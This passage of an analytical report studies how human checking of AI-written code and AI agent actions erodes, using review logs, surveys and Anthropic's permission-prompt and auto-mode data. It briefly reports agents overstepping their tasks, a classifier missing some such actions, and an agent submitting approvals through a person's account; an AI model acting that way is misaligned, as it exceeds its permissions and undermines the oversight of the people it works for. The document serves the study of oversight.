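Dekker's 2014 article cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). He suggests that where superiors do not want bad news, staff report less and more of them die. The finding is a reason to distrust a record with few incidents, but the correlation could have other causes, and the study did not follow how anyone's work changed. Dekker also cites later work by Amalberti, which finds that exceptional competence often goes with greater risk-taking. If so, the most skilled staff may work closest to the boundary, but this does not show whether they are drifting towards it.

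Following Cooper's suggestion, one can derive three predictions from drift theory. Practice should move toward the cheaper option more often than away from it, move faster where cost pressure is stronger, and keep moving while nothing goes wrong. The Alaska Airlines records agree with the first prediction, since the airline shortened the greasing interval once and then lengthened it four times. The falling use of the surgical checklist in Addis Ababa also agrees with it, and is better evidence of erosion because nobody selected that series on account of a later accident. The control checks in business aviation showed no clear trend. None of these records include a measure of cost pressure, so they cannot test the second prediction.

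Airlines have a method that could do better, the line operations safety audit, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the threats the crew meets and the errors it makes. Because the observer watches normal work, the audit can pick up the habits that Dekker says nobody would report. To detect drift, however, an airline would have to repeat the audit with the same definitions and a similar mix of routes, and compare the results with those of airlines under less pressure.

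Inspecting the equipment itself can also reveal problems that maintenance records don't show. In July 2002, more than two years after the crash, Alaska Airlines warned its mechanics about bearings on the MD-80's rudder trim tab, a small movable surface on the tail. A shop inspection of two aircraft had found extreme wear and little or no new grease, and one bearing had fallen apart when mechanics removed it. The task card required greasing at every C check, by then about 4,350 flight hours apart. The airline cut the interval to 1,200 hours, this time before anything failed in flight.

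## How checking changed as AI output grew

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers, telling them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses, employs several hundred engineers, and paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit. In this case, unlike in the hospital and airline records, the pressure on workers can be dated and measured. He et al. obtained the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

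The company approached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept climbing as they used it more. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of AI's effect is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average effect over the months after a developer started range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

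### Where the extra pull requests went

By the end of the period, the company was opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end, and their coverage passed that of human reviewers soon after the email.

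Because the total grew so much, these percentages give a poor idea of how much work people did. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the reported shares. I calculated its values from rounded figures.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
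| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with a comment rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before. In the study's monthly counts, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Output grew faster than commented reviews, and the extra pull requests were either approved silently or not reviewed by any human. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

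An approval without comments is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have approved without reading. Bots wrote about half of all the comments, so an AI reviewer may already have raised the points a human would have made. Human comments could therefore become rarer even if people read as closely as before.

The company shortened the overall wait for pull requests by sending fewer of them through careful review, which was no faster than before. During 2025, the time from first commit to completion for the slowest tenth of pull requests rose to a peak of about 66 hours or more, then fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a written human review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth began.

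### How much more each reviewer had to read

Dividing 3.1 by 1.5 gives about 2.1 times as many pull requests per reviewer (the study's figure is 2.0). The pull requests also got longer. The median length rose from 35 to 61 lines (1.74 times), while the mean rose only from about 247 to 288 lines (1.16 times). The means are calculated here from the developers' monthly totals, in which the researchers capped the largest 1% of pull requests.

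| Growth in lines per reviewer | Using the median | Using the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If coverage had stayed at 89% | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |
| With coverage at 68% | 2.75 times | 1.8 times |

The mean is the correct basis for total lines, but long generated files that few people read can inflate it. The median better reflects the pull request a reviewer typically opens. By either measure, reviewers who spent the same total time on review as before would have had 36% to 54% as much time for each line. Nobody measured reading time, so reviewers may have spent longer. The estimate also assumes that the changes people reviewed were as long as the ones they skipped. If the skipped ones were mostly short and routine, reviewers had more to read than the table suggests.

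### Open-source AI projects

This was one company with an unusual target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, provides broader data as part of a proposal to test whether developers understand the work they approve. It compares the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 public repositories and 224 organisations. It counts only what happened within eight weeks of a pull request's creation, so that older ones had no extra time to collect reviews.

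The study sorted merged pull requests by whether the code carried traces of an AI tool, such as a signature that the tool adds to a commit. It put 42 bulk accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, into a separate group that the table leaves out. I calculated the table's last two rows from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
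| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review coverage | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests with no trace of AI and to 36% on those with some. Much of the fall comes from pull requests getting longer. Reviewers wrote only about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, and they wrote as many on AI-assisted changes as on others. The per-line rate matters more if every added line is equally likely to contain a mistake, and less if the extra lines are generated files, which the study did not exclude.

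The timing also complicates the link to AI. By October 2025, comments on changes without traces of AI had already fallen to 72% of the early-2024 rate, though only about 3% of pull requests that quarter had such traces. The true share of pull requests made with AI was higher by an unknown amount, because some tools leave no mark. The study has no data between March 2024 and October 2025, so it cannot show whether the decline began before AI coding tools became common.

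Coverage held up better. The gap of about 8 percentage points between AI-assisted and other changes disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors. This suggests a few projects that merge many changes per contributor account for most of the gap.

People reviewed about half of the bulk accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, and these accounts grew from 5% to 15% of everything merged. Across all accounts, coverage fell from 76% to 68%. Without the bulk accounts it was 77% in both periods, so the whole decline comes from them (again my arithmetic). Some of the decline reflects a change in which projects were active. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' changes in June 2026. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so they may or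 may not have used AI.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of public projects, found that review became stricter. It used the full histories of projects where AI agents had opened pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people. Two of the researchers also worked on the company study, where coverage fell over much the same months.

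The difference may be real, since an open-source project and a company with a doubling target face different pressures. But it also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Some recorded approvals do not come from a person. Manji found at his own startup that an agent can submit an approval through a person's account (*Who Approved This?*, 2026).

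### Records outside software

Outside software, people describe the same pressure but have published few figures. Scientific peer review comes closest to having them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) notes that a large AI conference received more than 23,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, and that AI systems produced reviews there within a day. The journal *Organization Science* has described the growth in submissions as an unsustainable load on reviewers.

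They also cite Latona and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews tend to give higher scores and can raise a paper's chance of acceptance, particularly near the threshold. If so, the standard for borderline papers has loosened without any editor deciding it should, which resembles Cook and Rasmussen's marginal creep. However, the study compared reviews with and without AI help and did not track a journal's standard over time.

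The evidence from banking consists of opinions. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. Asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose reviewers' tendency to defer to the AI, and 27% chose badly aligned incentives. Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer of George Washington University's business school, told the magazine that companies will always be tempted to remove the human reviewers, because running both the agents and the people costs more. Hall clearly describes a cost gradient, but neither his comments nor the survey include counts of what reviewers actually did. Medicine, law and auditing also seem to lack public data series like the ones from software.

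### How well the pattern fits Rasmussen's model

The company had a cost gradient, but it was short of reviewers' time rather than money. Its monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The target counted merged pull requests, so changes waiting for a reviewer held the count back. Nobody set a similar target for review coverage, so a manager who watched only the merge count would have seen it rise without seeing coverage fall. This is an example of Dekker's feedback imbalance that is unusually easy to document.

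Drift theory predicts that practice moves faster where cost pressure is stronger. Consistent with this, coverage fell by 21 points at the company with the target and by less than one point among ordinary accounts in the open-source AI projects. This is a weak test because the two settings differ in many other ways, and projects whose maintainers feel little pressure to merge can leave pull requests open.

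The effort gradient is harder to establish. Approving silently takes less work than writing a comment, and silent approvals accounted for much of the growth. Practitioners also describe the mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues report one account in which an engineer facing 200 AI-generated pull requests in a work cycle will skim them. They treat such accounts as arguments to test and warn that AI may have written some of them.

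However, the company's records do not show reviewers giving AI code less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Review coverage therefore fell for all kinds of code, which fits a shortage of reviewers better than it fits misplaced trust in AI. Company-wide averages cannot settle whether individual reviewers relax as they gain experience, as *Habituation at the Gate* reports.

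The last element of the model is a boundary that people cannot see. The company had some warning signals, but they showed little cause for alarm. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. He et al. also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Developers who merged an AI-written change were 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than those who merged other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were mostly just busier.

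These signals would look much the same whether the company still had plenty of margin or very little. To revert a change, someone has to notice the fault and trace it to that change, which is harder when fewer people have read the code. The researchers rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss slow damage such as code that nobody can maintain.

### Decision or drift

Part of the change was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so in Snook's terms it was sailing rather than drifting at least some of the time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes companies that have gone further, including OpenAI and StrongDM, by building systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues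 for making this the norm and reserving human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

Other changes look more like a fading habit than a policy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work driven by AI models, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. This is one person's account, and no frontier laboratory had published figures on how well its staff understand the code their agents write.

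Drift can also include deliberate decisions. Alaska Airlines chose each longer greasing interval, and the regulator accepted it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone checked that something else still caught what human reviewers used to catch than whether the change was deliberate. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go without human review and to track the code that people no longer read. Their data do not show whether this company did either before review coverage fell.

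AI review is a safeguard of uncertain value. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, and developers' responses to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and most of the rest led to discussion. Thousands of accepted comments are a substantial benefit if they identified real faults. But developers' responses can't show how many faults the tool misses, which a company that replaces human reviewers also needs to know.

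AI review can also bring in more work. Xu and colleagues used GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment and compared projects before and after they adopted it. Submissions and maintainers' workload both rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests, but the increase from automated accounts lasted. Human-written pull requests moved through review faster than before, while those from automated accounts moved more slowly. Most of these accounts were simple rule-following programs, not AI agents, so agents could have a different effect. Still, the early surge fits Rasmussen's view that people use up the extra room a new safeguard gives them.

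Some maintainers have reduced the number of submissions instead of checking less. In January 2026 the cURL project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, stopped rewarding reports of security flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated ones. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 25.9% who called them a major problem.

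No study here has measured harm from thinner review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence against AI-written code being much worse to begin with, but it is weaker evidence about review, because the study compared AI and human authors, not changes that people had read and changes they had not. Data collection ended on 20 November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, after which the AI-written share of pull requests at the company with the target climbed fastest.

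## Whether reviewers check less as they gain experience with AI

To find out whether individual reviewers relax, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews span seven months of 2025, and nearly all the code came from Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

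### Approvals rose and comments fell

The researchers sorted each person's reviews by date and divided them into ten equal parts. The comment-only row below is the share left over after approvals and requests for changes.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
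| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes the wait before the review as well as the reading, so the increase could mean that people read more slowly or just that they started later.

From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The overall approval rate rose only from 30.1% to 36.8%. The larger rise in the table probably best describes the busier reviewers. The median reviewer had 17 reviews, too few to divide into ten useful parts, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) got almost the same curve from the same data using only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews.

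A higher approval rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers accepted more of the agents' work, because the rate is a share of reviews and one pull request can have several. If a reviewer goes from commenting twice before approving each pull request to commenting once, the approval rate rises from one in three to one in two, even though the reviewer accepts every pull request in both cases.

### What the controls can rule out

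All four agents received updates during 2025, so approvals could have risen because the code got better. To separate this effect from that of experience, the researchers fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had done. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of reviewers, and a later date for only 46%. But each person's review count rises with the date, so the model can separate the two effects only for people who reviewed at an uneven pace.

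Experience may also improve the code that the agent writes. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who assigned the agent's task was often the only person who reviewed its work. Someone who has assigned tasks to an agent fifty times probably chooses more suitable ones and gives clearer instructions, so the code would improve with that person's experience rather than with the date.

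The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, so the rise in approvals was not due to reviewers getting smaller changes. The most useful control is the code that people wrote in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes 30.7% of the time and people's changes 37.8% of the time. The rate for agents' changes rose to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people's changes fell to 29.1% in June. (It was lower still in July, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews.) Yu and colleagues later described the rate for people's changes as having no clear direction rather than falling, but on either description, reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone.

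This comparison assumes that people and agents kept doing the same kinds of work. If teams increasingly gave routine jobs to agents and kept the awkward ones for people, approvals would rise for agents and fall for people even if every reviewer read as closely as before.

The main gap is that nobody measured whether the agents' code improved. Suppose that each comment marks one fault and that reviewers initially find half of the faults (both assumptions are invented). The fall from 1.01 to 0.79 comments per review then has two opposite readings:

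| Per review | At the start | Later, if attention fell | Later, if the code improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults in the code | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| Share the reviewer finds | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| Comments | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Faults missed | 1.01 | 1.23 | 0.79 |

The records would look the same in both cases, but the reviewer misses about 22% more faults in one and about 22% fewer in the other.

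*Habituation at the Gate* favours falling attention as the explanation for rising approval rates. It argues that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before, whereas these reviewers also commented less. I don't find this convincing, because a reviewer who reads just as closely will write fewer comments when there are fewer faults, and one who trusts an agent for good reason may sensibly read less. The researchers also found that reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). Part of this correlation probably arises because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong tends to approve and has little to write.

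The September paper also looked for signs of falling attention in the text of the comments and found none. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The variety of vocabulary, number of references to the code and share of concrete requests also stayed roughly the same. People wrote fewer comments, but they were about as substantial. This counts somewhat against habituation, though a reviewer who skims most changes and reads a few properly would produce the same pattern.

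### Permission prompts and interruptions

Developers can also check an agent while it works. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. These requests are a separate safeguard from code review, because an action can have effects that never appear in the resulting code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. Researchers know little about whether people who read an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions it requests.

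Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

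Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. It also cautioned that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the change may just be people adjusting the default setting, which was manual approval.

There are further reasons for doubt. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February, a user needed about five sessions a day, and people who use an agent that much may have been readier to trust it from the start. Users also interrupted for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Some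 of the rise in interruptions may also come from the change in approval mode, because a user on manual approval can stop a bad step by rejecting it, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt.

Interrupting an agent only helps while the damage is still avoidable. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. If every action independently had that chance of being irreversible, which is surely not the case, a run of 100 unattended actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time.

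Among Anthropic staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop looks more like well-founded trust than closer watching.

Six months later, Anthropic took a less favourable view of manual approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many were clicking through reflexively. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual requests. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

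The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand involved a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The rejected plans show that people still read some of what Claude presents to them. But people can reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure only attention.

### Whether people catch a dangerous command

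Anthropic was arguing for a replacement called auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The company says auto mode matched or beat manual approval on every measure it tested, and in August 2026 it began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed 6 that the testers had refused.

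The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of habituation than any approval rate, because the researchers knew which commands should be refused. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people and isolates the effect of repetition only if they were randomly assigned to see it early or late. Habituation within a session explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

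The setting may account for some of that. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not delete their own files. People may look harder at work they care about. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than normal.

In Anthropic's other comparison with manual approval, a model graded the harm in real sessions that the company's safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves, and the result depends on what triggers a flag. For example, if a blocked action is enough to flag a session, the auto mode group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened.

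Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can run longer without interruption. The company reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The outside firms it worked with, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, tested the classifier against attacks but did not compare it with people. Still, the tester experiment does not make the company look good, since manual approval had been its default safeguard.

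Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. The classifier then in use missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, and Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so attentive users can catch such actions. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

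### Four explanations for the same record

Justified trust calibration means that people check less because they have good evidence that the work has become more reliable. Habituation means that repetition has dulled their attention, whether or not the risk has fallen. People may also be overloaded, still willing to check closely but with too much to check. Or they may have changed how they supervise and now catch errors at a different point.

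| Explanation | Approvals | Comments | Errors caught | Data that would separate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust calibration | Rise as the code improves, and fall after a bad release | Fall in step with faults | Fewer to catch, and no more slip through | Fault rates for each agent over time |
| Habituation | Rise with repetition, even if the code is no better | Fall | A smaller share, so more slip through | The same known errors, shown to a reviewer early and late |
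| Overload | Rise when the queue is long, for people's code too | Fall on busy days | A smaller share on busy days, recovering later | Length of the queue at each review |
| Changed supervision | Rise for single steps | Fall, or give way to tests and interruptions | About as many in total, at other points | Rejections, interruptions, test runs and repairs for the same task |

All four explanations predict more approvals and fewer comments, so approval logs alone cannot distinguish between them. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict about errors, which none of the code review logs here record.

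Overload is the easiest explanation to test on the 2025 review data, which give it little support. If it were the cause, busy reviewers would also have approved more human-written code, and they did not. Reviewers whose waiting times grew more were hardly more likely to become more approving (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be chance). The evidence for overload is stronger for permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this to users otherwise having to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt told the user too little. For instance, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how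 often automatic approval works out well.

The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers judge each agent on its merits or approve more out of habit. If they judged each agent on its merits, approval should have risen by different amounts for different agents. Among all repeat reviewers, it rose 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell 1.4 for Cursor. But among people who reviewed at least two agents, it rose by around 9 points for Codex, Copilot and Devin alike, which suggests a habit that people carry from one agent to the next. Neither pattern is firm, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the second comparison uses only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent. A study of people who switch to an unfamiliar agent would help. Reviewers who had learned to trust the old agent should check the new one closely for a while, while those acting out of habit would keep checking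 less.

Calibration could also explain some of the decline among the paid testers, who had seen dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. But it would be a poor reason to stop reading the prompts, because fifty harmless ones in a row rule out only danger rates above about 6% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence).

The case that experienced users supervise AI differently, rather than less, depends mostly on Anthropic's February data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears", but it cites the same measurements, so it adds no independent support. It also lists approval fatigue as a core vulnerability identified by both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity. Both views could be true if some users move to active monitoring while others approve actions without checking them. Showing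 that supervision has changed form without shrinking would require counting the errors that people catch by every method.

Planting known errors in the same reviewer's queue at different times would settle whether reviewers habituate. The paid-tester experiment is a rough version of this test.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers mostly report checking AI code harder than human code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same team, also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so the two papers evidently draw on one survey.

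Of the respondents, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% said they would block approval of AI-written code until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for human-written code. They were also less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes, and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

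These answers compare AI code with human code at one moment, whereas the 2025 logs show how the same people changed over time. Both findings can be true if reviewers start out suspicious of AI code and then relax, and approval in the logs was indeed lower for agents' changes in January 2025. AI code also gets somewhat more attention in other logs. Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code across 278,790 conversations, and AI code drew slightly more human comments at the company with the doubling target.

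The survey provides little information about whether reviewers relax their checks as they gain experience. People who had reviewed more AI code reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and disappeared in a comparison between groups. The relationship could be stronger among the same people over time, but a single survey cannot measure that.

Comment counts may be falling because reviewers run the code more and write less feedback, not necessarily because they check less. When survey respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent, running the code themselves moved up for AI changes, from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and writing feedback moved down, from 5.25 to 6.06. Some respondents came from the same collection of agent-written pull requests as the 400 reviewers, so this explanation is at least plausible for those reviewers, but nobody has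 matched the respondents' answers to their own review records.

There are good reasons to give the logs more weight than self-reports where they conflict. Few people like to admit that they approve code without reading it, and Rahman and colleagues warn that self-reports can differ from practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, so their behaviour did not match their intentions. However, the logs record what people did, but not how much they read.

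The survey summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers proposed code revisions, some labelled as human work and some as AI work. The label made no clear difference to whether developers accepted a revision, but more complex code led them to accept more of the wrong ones.

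## Traces that drift leaves before an accident

Approvals rise both when AI-written code improves and when reviewers stop reading it, so an organisation that wants to notice drift early must also look at other traces. In principle, people first change how they check, then the checks catch less, and only later does someone come to harm. Alaska Airlines began lengthening the interval between jackscrew greasings in 1988, and a jackscrew failed in 2000.

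The order of the three stages follows from how checks work, but none of the code review records covers one organisation through all three. The order can also fail to hold, because reviewers may miss more errors when the work gets harder, even if they check exactly as before.

| Stage | Trace | What it measures | Innocent reason it might move | What else to look at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
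| Practice | Gap between written and observed work | How often people work as the procedure says | The procedure is out of date | What the dropped step used to catch |
| Practice | Renewed waivers | Exceptions that have become permanent | The rule never suited this equipment | Whether anyone re-examined the reason |
| Practice | Skipped steps | Checks left out | More exempt cases | The same count for one type of case |
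| Practice | Silent approvals | Approvals with no written comment | There was nothing to object to | Unbroken runs of approvals |
| Practice | Comments per 1,000 lines | Written feedback relative to output | Longer generated files | Comments per pull request |
| Practice | Minutes per item | Time spent checking | Reviewers have become faster | Catch rate |
| Detection | Catch rate on seeded defects | Share of known errors that checkers find | Harder planted defects | Catch rate by type of defect |
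| Detection | Near misses | Errors that something stopped late | Staff report more readily | Volume of work, and who reported |
| Detection | Errors found later | Errors that got past the check | Somebody searched old work | Hours spent searching |
| Outcome | Reverts, incidents, harm | Failures that someone noticed | More work or more users | Counts as well as rates |

### Changes in practice

Someone has to observe or record the work to find where it differs from the written procedure. The recorder on the Gulfstream that crashed at Bedford held data from 175 earlier takeoffs, but apparently nobody had compared them with the checklist before the crash.

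A waiver is formal permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time. A single renewal means little, but a waiver renewed five times for the same unexamined reason has in effect replaced the rule. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a permission list. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes 14 metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research, suggests that companies list the actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, including none. Comparing successive editions of such a list would show which permissions had widened and when. A company may have good reasons to widen them, so it would also help to know what evidence it had each time.

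Silent approvals are easy to count, and *Habituation at the Gate* suggests flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer and having someone inspect those changes again. The length that should trigger a flag depends on the normal approval rate. If reviewers approve 42% of the time, as they did late in that study, and the reviews are independent, the chance of ten approvals in a row is about 1 in 5,000. At 97%, the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, it is about 3 in 4. A limit of ten would therefore flag almost nobody who reviews pull requests and nearly everybody who answers prompts.

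The rate of comments per thousand lines depends on a minority of changes. In the open-source AI projects studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests from ordinary accounts had any comment on specific lines. A project's rate can also change a lot when a few busy commenters leave. The researchers reduced this problem by counting at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request. They also warn against treating a stable rate as evidence that people understand the code, or a falling rate as proof that they don't.

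They also suggest looking at transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents, which could show how often and how long people inspect the output and how much they question it. Companies have not yet piloted most of these measures.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that automatically tracks how researchers spend their time, including on oversight, and lists privacy as one difficulty. The time spent per item is most useful for spotting reviews that were too short. If someone approves a 600-line change 20 seconds after opening it, they have not read it. Longer times are much less informative, because a window can stay open through lunch and an experienced reviewer may need only half the time a beginner does.

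### Testing checkers with planted defects

A seeded defect is an error that somebody plants in a piece of work to test whether the reviewer finds it. The person who planted it records the result and removes the error before it can do harm. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers find.

Suppose that reviewers catch 80% at first and that the team wants to notice a fall to 70%. The observed rate varies by chance, so the team has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm when the rate has really fallen to 70%, the standard approximation for the number of planted defects is

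n = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.282 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 155

The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. The team would raise the alarm if reviewers found 115 or fewer of the 155.

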